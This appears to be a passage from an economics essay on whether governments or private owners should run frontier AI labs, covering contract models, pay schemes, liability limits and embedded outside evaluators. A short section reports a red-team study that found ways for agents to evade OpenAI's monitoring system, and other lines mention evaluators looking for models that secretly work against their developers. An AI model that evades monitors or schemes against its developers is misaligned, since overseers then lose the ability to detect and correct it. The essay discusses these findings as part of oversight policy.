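If savings are harmless, a private owner achieves the best possible result and a public owner achieves three quarters of it. The private owner does better than the uninformed public owner until the damage reaches 25 cents per dollar saved, and worse beyond that point. Unseen risk therefore favours public ownership only if the risk is large enough, and nobody can observe whether it is.

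The uninformed public owner does surprisingly well in the middle of the table. He takes half of every saving, which discourages cost-cutting as a 50 per cent tax would, and that is the right rate when each saving causes damage worth half the amount saved. The informed owner does worse there because he deducts the damage first and then takes half of what is left, which discourages the manager too much.

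A manager who is easier to replace keeps even less. If the damage is 90 cents and λ is 0.2, the uninformed public owner would reach the best possible result by accident. But the people who run frontier labs have scarce skills, so a λ near 1 is probably more realistic.

### How much the owner needs to know

The uninformed owner in the example acts as if savings did no damage, but being unable to see damage is no reason to assume there is none. Suppose the official cannot judge any particular saving but knows that a dollar saved does 90 cents of damage on average. He will then treat each dollar saved as worth 10 cents to the government. The manager bargains over those 10 cents and puts in effort of 0.25, and society gets back the full 0.75.

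Knowing the damage from each cost saving, rather than only the average, would change nothing in this example. Suppose two savings are worth a dollar each, and one does 80 cents of damage while the other does a full dollar. An official who can tell them apart lets the manager keep 10 cents from the first and nothing from the second, while one who knows only the average lets him keep 5 cents from each. The manager expects a total of 10 cents either way, so he works equally hard. An official who could tell the savings apart would still accept both, because neither does more damage than it is worth.

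The uninformed owner, then, doesn't know the ratio of damage to savings. In many public services, the owner could estimate it. For example, a prison authority could compare injuries across dozens of prisons that had hired cheaper guards, then apply the average to a prison it had never visited. The owner of a frontier lab has no set of past catastrophes to compare.

He can still guess, and in this example a rough guess avoids most of the loss. The true figure below is always 90 cents.

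| What the official believes a dollar saved does | Manager's effort | Result for society |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 25 | −15 |
| 50 cents | 6.25 | −1.25 |
| 60 cents | 4 | 0 |
| 80 cents | 1 | 1 |
| 90 cents | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| A full dollar | 0 | 0 |

Any guess between 60 cents and a dollar leaves society no worse off than if nobody had cut costs. A guess of 80 cents works better than the true figure because it offsets the public manager's weak incentives. An official who assumes the worst and refuses everything gives up very little here, but would give up 75 if the savings were harmless.

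The government's belief affects the lab only if the manager needs its permission. A private lab puts in effort of 100 whatever officials believe, unless a rule or a payment lets them influence it. Beliefs therefore matter more under public ownership, for better or worse. Two public owners with equally little evidence could run very different labs if one assumed 90 cents of damage and the other assumed none.

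### Why weak incentives can reassure buyers

An official who doesn't know the ratio offers only one protection, which is that his manager keeps less of any savings. Economists have long used a similar idea to explain why nonprofit organisations exist. In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed a theory he called contract failure. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, explains it with hospitals. Patients often arrive in an emergency and cannot compare providers, so they have reason to prefer one that is not run mainly to make profits for shareholders. On this theory, ownership matters most when buyers are least able to judge what they are getting, which is the opposite of the claim that ownership is irrelevant.

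*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) turned the idea into a model. An entrepreneur takes the customer's money first and chooses the quality afterwards. In an ordinary firm he can keep whatever he saves by skimping, but in a nonprofit he can spend the profits only on perks such as better offices or longer holidays. A dollar of perks is worth only *d* dollars to him, where *d* is less than one. Each unit of quality he withholds also makes him worse off by an amount *a*, because his reputation suffers or because he cares about his customers.

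The owner of an ordinary firm cuts quality until cutting another unit would save him only a. The head of a nonprofit stops sooner, when cutting another unit would save a/d, because he takes the savings as perks and values each dollar of them at only d. If quality q costs q²/2 to produce, the ordinary firm chooses q = a and the nonprofit chooses q = a/d. When perks are worth half as much as cash (d = 1/2), the nonprofit's quality is twice as high.

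But if a is zero, both choose the lowest possible quality, because weak incentives multiply whatever reason the entrepreneur already has to care about quality but cannot create one. When nobody can see safety, customers cannot punish skimping, so reputation gives the head of a lab little reason to avoid it. That leaves his conscience, and he has to guess how much harm skimping would do.

In this model, customers can observe quality, but a court cannot verify it. Glaeser and Shleifer attribute the difficulty in nursing homes and schools more to gaps in the contract than to ignorant customers. They cite Burton Weisbrod's earlier finding that for-profit nursing homes used more sedatives than nonprofit ones, a cheap way to keep patients calm. A visitor could notice the sedation, even if a court would struggle to say how much was too much. However, Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that customers who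 are bad at monitoring will choose nonprofits, as will governments that are bad at monitoring their contractors.

In the re-solved 1997 model, the public lab cuts costs less even if its manager has no conscience, because finding savings takes effort and he puts in less of it when the reward is smaller. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, skimping takes no effort, so anyone who gains from it even slightly will do it unless something else stops him.

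A frontier lab can make some savings that take effort and others that take none. Working out how to monitor a model with a tenth of the computing power takes months of skilled work, and a public manager who keeps half the gain may not bother. Dropping the last two weeks of safety tests takes no work, so half the saving is still worth having, and a public manager under an uninformed official would drop them as readily as a private manager would. For effortless savings like this, public ownership loses its advantage unless the official has a view about the damage.

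*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, points out that poor work often takes less effort as well as less money, so a manager who cannot take profits may still skimp to have more free time. It concludes that nonprofits and ordinary firms will both cheat customers who cannot judge quality. The same could happen in a public lab, where a manager on a fixed salary might shorten safety tests because they are hard work and often delay a release. Part of the article's argument relies on competition driving the price down to what the worst product is worth. That part does not apply to a state lab funded by the legislature, which faces no such price.

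Other critics point to organisations that the theory does not explain. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) gives the example of dentists, who mostly work for profit even though their patients know far less than they do. Hansmann wrote, in a reply to a critic, that contract failure is much weaker for nonprofits that sell services than for those that rely on donations. These are good objections to the claim that contract failure explains which organisations exist. They are weaker evidence about safety, because patients might accept for-profit dentists even if nonprofit dentists were more careful.

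Some AI labs already have structures of this kind. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* opens with Anthropic. Anthropic's founders made it a benefit corporation, which has a public purpose alongside profit, and gave control to a charitable trust with independent trustees. Investors can still profit, so the company lacks the ban on distributing profits that Glaeser and Shleifer's argument depends on. The trust changes who makes the decisions but not who gains when the company cuts costs. In terms of the 1997 model, the trust's value for safety depends on whether the trustees know more than the uninformed official or care enough to make a cautious guess.

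Glaeser and Shleifer also expect very profitable firms to avoid nonprofit status, because their founders would have more money than they could enjoy as perks. If they are right, the labs with the most money at stake are the least likely to choose weak incentives.

### Deadline pressure in a state lab

A government that owned a frontier lab might want results fast, for instance because a rival country was close behind. A manager who expected promotion for finishing early and dismissal for finishing late would have a strong reason to cut safety work, even if he kept none of the savings. Public managers' weaker incentive to cut costs could then disappear.

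The public condition can test how much pressure this would take. Suppose that each dollar's worth of money or time saved brings the manager a personal reward worth k, on top of the half he gets by bargaining. With λ = 1 and the damage unseen, his condition becomes:

(½ + k)c′(e) = 1

When k reaches ½, the condition for the public manager is the same as the private condition. In the worked example, the public manager's effort rises from 25 to 100 and the result for society falls from −15 to −80, as under private ownership. At higher values of k, the state lab is worse than a private lab under no pressure. If k is 1, effort rises to 225 and the result for society is −195.

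But private labs face deadlines too. If competition rewards a private manager in the same way, his condition becomes (1 + k)c′(e) = 1, and he still puts in more effort than a public manager under equal pressure. With k at ½ for both, the private lab scores −195 and the state lab −80. The order reverses only if the pressure on the state lab exceeds the pressure on the private lab by more than 50 cents per dollar saved. The objection therefore holds if a crash military programme replaces a fairly relaxed company, but not if a state lab takes over from companies already racing one another, unless the government applies considerably more pressure than the market did.

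A deadline might also make the manager harder to replace, since a newcomer would need months to catch up. That would raise λ and strengthen his bargaining position. But the example already sets λ to its maximum of 1, so this effect alone could never give him more than half of a saving.

Pressure could do further harm by taking time away from safety work. In the published model, the two kinds of effort are separate, so more of one does not mean less of the other. Hart and colleagues mention an earlier version in which the two competed. If they do compete, a rush to save time would also crowd out the safety work that researchers do from personal commitment, in both public and private labs.

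The calculation assumes that officials approve anything that speeds up the work because they cannot see the damage. Officials who could see the damage but cared little about it would produce much the same result, and better information would not help.

### When the lab knows more than its owner

An official can rely on the average ratio of damage to saving only if the manager does not exploit it. Suppose that the manager can tell dangerous savings from nearly harmless ones but the official cannot, and that the dangerous ones save more money for the same effort. If the official rewards all savings at the average rate, the manager will look only for dangerous ones, and the true ratio will be higher than the average the official relied on.

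Private information can also stop the two sides from reaching the deals that the 1997 model assumes. The economist Patrick Schmitz has spent two decades studying how this changes models of ownership.

*Information Gathering, Transaction Costs, and the Property Rights Approach* (Schmitz, 2006) considers a party that can privately learn how much it could earn if bargaining failed. An AI lab might, for example, find out what another buyer would pay for its model before negotiating with the government. Gathering such information helps one side get a larger share but creates nothing of value. In standard property-rights models, if only one party makes an investment, that party should usually be the owner. Schmitz showed that wasteful information gathering can reverse this result, so that the other party should own the assets.

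Besley and Ghatak (2001), in *Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods*, modelled goods that both sides care about, as a government and a safety-minded lab might both care about safety. They concluded that the party that values such a good more should own it, whatever each party's technical ability. That would favour government ownership if the government cares more than the lab about preventing a catastrophe. But Schmitz (2021), in *Optimal Ownership of Public Goods under Asymmetric Information*, showed that this conclusion depends on each side knowing how much the other cares.

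In his model, each party invests in the good, and then one of them, chosen at random, makes the other a final offer to work together. Each party privately knows whether it values the good highly. The proposer asks for a payment that only a party with a high valuation would accept, so the other refuses if its valuation is low. If each has an 80 per cent chance of valuing the good highly, there is a 16 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.2) that the proposer has a high valuation and the other party has a low one. They then fail to work together, although it would have been worthwhile.

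When the deal fails, the owner can still use its own investment, but the other party's investment is wasted. Knowing this, the non-owner invests 10 per cent less than it would if both knew everything. If the two care equally about the good, the one that can invest more cheaply should therefore be the owner. With AI safety that would probably be the lab, whose staff know its models best. The argument applies to a lab that values safety as a charity values its cause, but offers little support for ownership by a lab that cares only about profit.

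However, *When Should the Government Own the Physical Assets* (Schmitz, 2024) finds that when a non-governmental organisation privately learns how good a public good is, government ownership becomes more attractive if high quality is relatively unlikely. Otherwise, ownership by the organisation becomes more attractive. If this carries over to AI, a government would have more reason to own a lab if it thought the lab's safeguards would probably turn out badly than if it expected them to work.

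Schmitz (2023) revisits the 1997 model in *The Proper Scope of Government Reconsidered* and finds that private information causes different kinds of failure after the effort has been made, depending on who owns the facility. He also finds that ownership matters even when the parties can write contracts with incentive payments. This is consistent with Hart, whose claim that ownership makes no difference applies only to complete contracts. *Public-Private Partnerships, Asymmetric Information, and Incomplete Contracts* (Schmitz 2025) models a contractor that is the only party to learn the cost of adapting a public good to new circumstances. An AI lab would be in that position if a government asked it to add a safeguard after release, and it could exaggerate the cost.

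All these failures require one side to know something that the other does not. If nobody knows how dangerous a cost saving is, neither side has private information about the danger when they bargain. They can agree on the basis of a shared guess, and the agreement will be only as good as that guess. In that respect, a lab and its owner have less trouble with each other when neither can observe safety than when only one of them can.

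Safety may not stay invisible to everyone. Research on a model's danger is likely to succeed first inside the lab that built it. If the lab's staff learn that a cheaper test misses something important and do not tell the owner, the owner can be worse off than when nobody knew, because the manager can now choose the savings whose damage the owner underestimates.

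## Can pay, penalties or inspection replace seeing the risk?

An owner who cannot judge each saving might pay for results instead. He could promise the head of the lab a large bonus for good products and no disasters, and leave the details to her. Investors have long paid fund managers this way, and a fund can also look excellent for years before it loses everything.

### How an unskilled manager can look skilled

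In *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, Foster and Young (2010) asked whether any pay contract could reward skilled fund managers and screen out unskilled ones. Suppose a skilled manager beats the market by 10 per cent every year and, for simplicity, that the market stays flat on average.

An unskilled manager with a fund of $100 million can imitate this record. He sells other investors a promise that they will get everything in his fund if share prices fall below a certain level during the year, which he sets so that the chance of this is 1 in 11. A fair price for the promise is $10 million, because adding that to the fund gives the buyers a 1 in 11 chance of receiving $110 million. If prices stay above that level, which has a probability of 10/11 (about 91 per cent), he keeps the $10 million and reports a gain of 10 per cent. If they fall below it, he loses the whole fund.

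The bet is fair, so on average his investors earn nothing and still pay his fees. But he can repeat it every year, and until he loses, his results are identical to the skilled manager's. The chance that he wins five years in a row is (1/1.1)^5, or 62 per cent, and the chance that he wins ten in a row is 39 per cent.

The same trick works for any return. If the skilled manager earns an extra return of r a year for T years, the imitator can match him with a probability of 1/(1 + r)^T. As long as the contract never makes a manager pay anything back out of his own pocket, the imitator can expect at least that fraction of the skilled manager's pay. Foster and Young proved that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones using only their record of returns.

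Judging a fund manager's skill from his results takes too long, as does judging a lab's safety from a record without a catastrophe. Noe and Young (2012), in *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector*, consider an investor who thinks a manager is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. If the manager beats the market by 8 per cent a year, the investor needs about 38 years of results to be 95 per cent sure that he is skilled.

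### Why postponed bonuses and deposits fail

If investors hold back the bonus for five years, the unskilled manager still collects it 62 per cent of the time. Delaying a bonus can even increase it. Noe and Young describe a trader who gains 5 per cent a year by taking a 5 per cent risk of ruin, and who receives a fifth of the gains. Five annual bonuses would total 5 per cent of the original fund. A single bonus at the end would be 5.6 per cent, because the gains compound. The trader has a 77 per cent chance of avoiding ruin long enough to collect it.

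Clawbacks, which let investors recover past bonuses after a collapse, have the same weakness. Investors have nothing to recover if the collapse comes after the clawback period, and a manager who returns all his bonuses is no worse off than if he had never earned them. Some investment banks have proposed paying bonuses in bonds that lose value if the bank gets into trouble. Noe and Young point out that riskier banks must pay more interest on these bonds, which offsets the banker's expected loss and leaves him no reason to be careful.

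Investors could also demand a deposit that the manager forfeits if the fund collapses. Suppose the bonus after five years is $10 million. The imitator has a 62 per cent chance of winning it and a 38 per cent chance of losing the deposit, so a deposit of about $16.4 million would make the gamble worthless to him. The skilled manager would never forfeit the deposit, but he would give up the $10 million he could have gained by investing that money himself at 10 per cent a year for five years. That loss equals his bonus, so a deposit large enough to deter the imitator would deter him too.

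Noe and Young allow one exception, for severe personal penalties. A prison sentence for losing the fund would not affect a manager who never lost it. But in practice even good managers are sometimes unlucky, so the threat would frighten many of them away, and courts would hesitate to punish someone for a legal investment that went wrong.

### Paying a lab to avoid disaster

A lab that skips safety work makes a similar bet. It spends less and releases its models sooner, and in most years nothing terrible happens. Until a disaster comes, shareholders see rising revenue and ministers see a national lab that meets its deadlines. Neither can tell from these results whether the lab was careful, so stock awards and promotions would reward careless managers along with careful ones.

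Bonuses large enough to make any manager careful might spare an owner from having to identify the careful ones, but they are expensive. Noe and Young show why by comparing two employees, each of whom can do the job properly at a personal cost of £10,000.

In one example, a scientist's effort gives a 1 per cent chance of an invention worth £1 billion. Her employer can promise her £1 million for the invention, which costs £10,000 on average because she earns it only one time in a hundred. In the other, a risk manager's effort removes a 1 per cent chance that a £1 billion bank will collapse. The bank can reward him only when it survives, which it would do 99 per cent of the time without his effort. The bonus must still be £1 million to make the effort worth his while, but the bank now pays it every time. If he dislikes risk as much as an average person, the bonus falls to about £330,000, which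 is still 33 times the £10,000 his effort costs him.

Suppose careful work at a frontier lab cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but takes effort that the head of the lab values at $100,000. To make that effort worthwhile, the bonus for a year without a catastrophe must be at least $100,000 ÷ 0.009, or about $11 million. A private company could pay that more easily than a government could, since voters rarely tolerate such bonuses for public employees. But the company's shareholders would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so they have less reason to pay. Neither owner can work out the right amount, because nobody knows how much the careful work reduces the risk. If it reduced the risk by a tenth as much, the bonus would have to be about $111 million.

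Owners could instead base pay on having fewer near misses, which happen often enough to count, but that would also reward a lab for not looking for them.

### Where labs differ from funds

Deposits should work better for labs than for funds. A skilled fund manager who locks money away gives up the higher returns he could have earned on it. A careful lab has no such returns to lose, so a deposit would cost careful and careless labs about the same, and careless labs would lose it more often. But the deposit would have to be very large. If skipping safety work gained a lab $200 million and added one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, the penalty would have to exceed $20 billion to deter this, and it could be collected only if people survived the catastrophe. Liability law and insurance have the same limits.

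The imitating fund manager also knows that he is gambling, and at what odds, because a market prices his promise. The head of a lab may sincerely believe that her safety work is good enough when it isn't, and bonuses and penalties do little to correct an honest mistake. Noe and Young note that a fund manager can also be "simply delusional" about his own ability.

Extinction would be a severe personal penalty for anyone running a lab, and for the minister or shareholder above them. This may well make them more careful than a trader who risks only other people's money. But their fear depends on how large they believe the risk is, and nobody can measure the risk. Someone who puts it at one in a million will not give up much to reduce it. Someone who puts it at 10 per cent may still press on if they expect a rival to build the same system, because stopping would protect them very little. A catastrophe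 short of extinction, such as one that killed a million people in another country, might not threaten them at all.

Many people at the labs also care about strangers. Noe and Young conclude that banks should rely less on bonuses and more on ethical values, such as a duty of care to customers. This is good advice for a lab under any owner, since people who value safety for its own sake don't need to be paid for every hour they spend on it. But the owner still has to identify those people when hiring, and a careless applicant can express the same concern for safety as a careful one.

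### Inspectors inside the labs

Foster and Young argue that postponed bonuses and clawbacks must come with transparency about what managers hold and how they trade. An investor who could see that a manager had promised away the whole fund would know about the risk before the fund collapsed. Noe and Young give the example of military sentries. American military law allows the death penalty for a sentry who sleeps at his post in wartime, whether or not the enemy comes. The rule works because others can check whether a sentry is awake.

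Frontier labs began to admit inspectors of this kind in 2026. Before that, outside groups had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and inspectors cannot learn about these procedures by testing the model alone.

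On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove sensitive information in categories set beforehand, and it decides what belongs in them.

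These terms are better than earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a report from August using only Anthropic's own document. Anthropic had the right to block the review's publication, though it removed nothing.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four groups. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. The other two are Apollo Research, which looks for models that secretly work against their developers, and Transluce, which will check the quality of OpenAI's own safety tests. Apollo and Transluce have both described their terms in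 detail.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they can see more than the agreed material. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo's team cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently. Both groups may explain how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions.

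| Inspectors | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | No veto; Anthropic can redact set categories of information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training records and monitoring systems | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
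| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models that it uses only internally |

Mowshowitz considers these terms a retreat from the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. By early December, Apollo's head of research was also complaining that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

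Even the better terms at Anthropic left the public with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster the company was improving its models. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and a list of the important evidence it had to leave out. It acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

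Redaction is not always this heavy. Earlier in the year, METR examined the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

All of these arrangements depend on the labs' consent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objected in September that METR had too few staff and close social ties to people at the labs, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. The last objection still applies under the October terms, because Anthropic could end its agreement with METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

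Illinois will take that choice away from the labs. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any American state. Auditors who come once a year may see less than a team that works in the building all year, but a lab that dislikes their conclusions cannot cancel the next audit.

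### Can inspectors judge what they see?

Inspectors do well when they can compare a lab's work with a clear standard. For METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October, two researchers spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it, and they found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when they started. That gap was worth closing whatever the probability of a catastrophe, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

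Inspectors can also check whether a lab's argument supports its conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on models automating AI research and found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

Measuring something is much harder, even with good access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews for the October assessment. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa reports that METR treated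 this as very loose evidence. An estimate of the probability of a catastrophe would be even less certain, because that probability leaves no evidence like the test scores and computing records that reflect the speed of progress.

Inspectors must also judge whether a lab is doing the right safety work. No rule settles this, and a few people cannot read all the material, so inspectors will probably rely on AI models. METR has already used free access to Anthropic's models mostly to analyse data.

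Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models have this kind of judgement in *TASTE* (August 2026). They asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals, and compared the answers with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans and 50 per cent for guessing.

With 92 pairs, someone who guessed every answer would score 60 per cent or better about one time in 26, and the best of several guessing models would reach that score more often. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored close to chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. These models can do a great deal of expert work, so the result suggests that the ability to judge safety research does not simply improve along with other abilities, though the test is too small to establish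 much more.

The human figure is more encouraging. Suppose half of the savings that a lab proposes are dangerous, and an inspector judges each one correctly 77 per cent of the time. If the owner accepts only the savings that the inspector approves, 23 per cent of them will be dangerous instead of 50 per cent. If the inspector were right only 60 per cent of the time, 40 per cent would be dangerous.

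But judging research proposals is a different task, and the experts' labels are opinions. If most experts shared a mistaken idea about what makes a model dangerous, an inspector could agree with them every time and still approve the wrong savings. Choosing the better of two plans also doesn't show whether either is good enough, which a lab's owner needs to know before deciding whether to release a model.

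### Does inspection work better under public ownership?

Inspection is worth more to an owner who can act on it. In the property-rights model's worked example, society's loss under a public owner became a small gain when the owner could see the damage. Seeing it made no difference under a private owner, who did not bear the damage. An inspector's report changes nothing at such a lab unless it reaches someone who can stop the cost-cutting, such as a regulator or an independent board. For example, Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the foundation that oversees OpenAI.

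A government can inspect a lab without owning it. Bank examiners have legal authority to work inside private banks, and Anthropic has given itself until 15 December to propose how governments could support inspectors in AI labs, according to EconoTimes. Regulators with both the right to enter a lab and the power to halt a release could get much of what ownership offers while the lab stayed private.

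Secrecy obstructs inspection under both private and public ownership, though in different ways. A private lab hides information that could help its competitors. A public owner would have no commercial reason to hide such information from its own officials, and could order staff to show them everything. If the government owned several labs, it could also let inspectors compare them without worrying that one would profit from another's methods.

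Under government ownership, the public and outside researchers might see less than they do now. A government that regarded its lab as a military asset would probably classify much of the work. Inspectors would then need security clearances, which the government can refuse or withdraw. METR can at least report that Anthropic removed evidence and describe what kind, whereas an inspector who did the same in a classified programme could go to prison. The Freedom of Information Act lets people request records from federal agencies, though not from private companies, but it exempts classified information.

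Nationalisation could also remove some inspectors. American states generally cannot regulate the federal government without its consent, so the Illinois audits would probably not apply to a lab that the federal government owned and ran. Congress and the agencies' own inspectors general could still examine the lab in secret. They could discover as much as METR does if they hired equally expert staff, but outside experts would be less able to notice their mistakes.

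## What changes when the harm exceeds everything the owner has?

A frontier lab could violate Hart and colleagues' assumption that a cost saving never does more damage than it is worth. In the earlier example, saving a million dollars caused a thousand deaths on average. At $10 million a life, a common figure in American regulation, the damage would be 10,000 times the saving.

Catastrophic harm can exceed everything the owner has, so no court could make them pay for all of it. In the most extreme case, no compensation could be paid because neither the owner nor the victims would survive.

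### When a saving does more damage than it is worth

As in the earlier example, suppose that effort e saves 20√e million dollars and that nobody could replace the public manager. Now suppose each dollar saved causes three dollars of damage instead of 90 cents (b = 3c). Society does best if nobody cuts costs, in which case the net benefit is zero.

If everyone can see the damage, a public owner achieves this easily. The official would refuse any such cut, and the manager knows it, so he doesn't look for one.

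A private manager can make the cut without permission, so the government has to pay him not to. Dropping the cut avoids damage of 60√e and gives up a saving of 20√e, so the two sides together gain 40√e. They split this gain equally, so the manager gets the 20√e he would have saved plus another 20√e. He maximises 40√e − e by putting in effort of 400. He comes up with a cut that would save 400 and do 1,200 of damage, and the government pays him 800 to drop it. The public avoids the damage, but the 400 spent on devising the cut is wasted.

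Something similar has happened with pollution. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss (2015) found that Russian chemical plants produced much more of certain greenhouse gases as waste once they could earn carbon credits for destroying them.

If nobody can see the damage, nobody objects to the cuts and they go ahead under either owner.

| Owner | Can the government see the damage? | Effort | Saving made | Damage done | Result for society |
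|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Private | Yes | 400 | 0 | 0 | −400 |
| Public | No | 25 | 100 | 300 | −225 |
| Private | No | 100 | 200 | 600 | −500 |

Public ownership is better in both cases. Its advantage is 275 when nobody can see the damage and 65 when each dollar saved does 90 cents of damage.

Under private ownership, seeing the damage improves the result by only 100, because the prospect of payment attracts so much wasted effort. If each dollar saved did more than five dollars of damage, society would lose more by paying the manager than by letting the cuts go ahead unseen. A real government would probably stop paying long before that and ban the dangerous practice. But a ban works only if officials can define the practice in law and prove violations in court. Otherwise the government would have a strong reason to buy the lab.

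As before, a rough belief about the average damage is enough for a public owner. An official who thinks that cuts do more harm than good can refuse them all, so again none are made.

### When the owner cannot pay

Courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes, but only up to what the company owns. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm has no more financial reason to avoid causing harm worth ten times its assets than harm that would just bankrupt it, so it takes too little care and does too much of the risky activity. It also has little reason to insure against damages it would never pay.

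Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a lab's owner has $1 trillion, and a $20 billion precaution would cut the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The precaution is worth $50 billion to society (0.5 per cent of $10 trillion) but only $5 billion to the owner, who can lose at most $1 trillion and so would refuse to pay for it.

| What the owner can lose | Value of the precaution to the owner | Would the owner spend $20 billion on it? |
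|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | No |
| $1.5 trillion | $7.5 billion | No |
| $4 trillion | $20 billion | Indifferent |
| $10 trillion | $50 billion | Yes |

The $1.5 trillion in the table is Anthropic's value at the price of its first public share sale in November, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). Victims could collect much less, because the shares would collapse after a catastrophe. The company had $131 billion on hand in October, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

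The calculation above assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Shavell found that a negligence rule, under which only careless firms pay, is less sensitive to the firm's wealth. Under that rule, taking the precaution in the example would free the owner from all liability, which is worth $10 billion to an owner with $1 trillion. That is still too little to justify the precaution, but an owner with more than $2 trillion would now take it. However, the court would have to decide that a careful lab would have taken the precaution, and nobody can measure how much the precaution reduces the risk.

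The economist Randolph Beard noticed in 1990 that limited wealth can also lead a firm to take more care. A firm that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on care to its victims anyway, so care costs the firm less than it appears to. But Trout (2025), following Shavell, points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that this effect matters less when disasters are unlikely. In the example, it lowers the real cost of the precaution from $20 billion to $19.9 billion.

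Trout cites strong evidence of this problem from cases of environmental damage, including Judson Boomhower's (2019) work on oil and gas firms in Texas. When the state began requiring financial guarantees that bankruptcy could not wipe out, small firms produced less and did less environmental damage, and much of their production moved to larger firms with better records.

Some private owners might pay for the precaution anyway. A pension fund that holds shares in thousands of companies would lose far more in a $10 trillion catastrophe than its stake in one lab is worth. But such funds will have little influence over Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, shows that a company set up by the seven founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. Anthropic's independent trust can elect a majority of the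 directors.

Because Anthropic is a benefit corporation, its directors could spend $20 billion on a precaution that shareholders would refuse. Little forces them to, since Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over how directors balance shareholders' interests against other people's.

### Would a government's money change this?

The American government collects more than $5 trillion a year in taxes and can borrow much more, so it could pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe over time. In the table, an owner that rich takes the precaution.

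But courts might not make the government pay. In April 1947, fertiliser from government plants exploded aboard ships at Texas City and killed nearly 600 people. The Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that the victims could not sue the government, because the law that allows such claims exempts decisions involving official discretion. In 1955, Congress voted to compensate them. If an official weighed cost against danger and decided to shorten safety tests at a state-owned lab, that decision might well be exempt too.

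Even if the government did pay, the money would come from taxpayers, not from the official who made the decision. In a domestic catastrophe, many of those taxpayers would also be victims. A benevolent official would take the precaution even if the Treasury were empty, because she counts the whole $50 billion as a gain. The decision depends on how much of the harm the decision-maker takes into account, and a large budget doesn't guarantee that she will consider all of it.

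A government would also have to pay for much of the relief after a catastrophe at a private lab, so it has a financial reason to require the precaution whoever owns the lab.

An owner's beliefs about the risk can matter more than its wealth in deciding whether to take a precaution. A private owner with $1 trillion who thought the precaution cut the risk from 10 per cent to 5 per cent would value it at $50 billion and take it. A government that was ready to pay the full $10 trillion, but thought the precaution cut the risk from 0.01 per cent to 0.005 per cent, would value it at $500 million and refuse.

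### What insurers will cover

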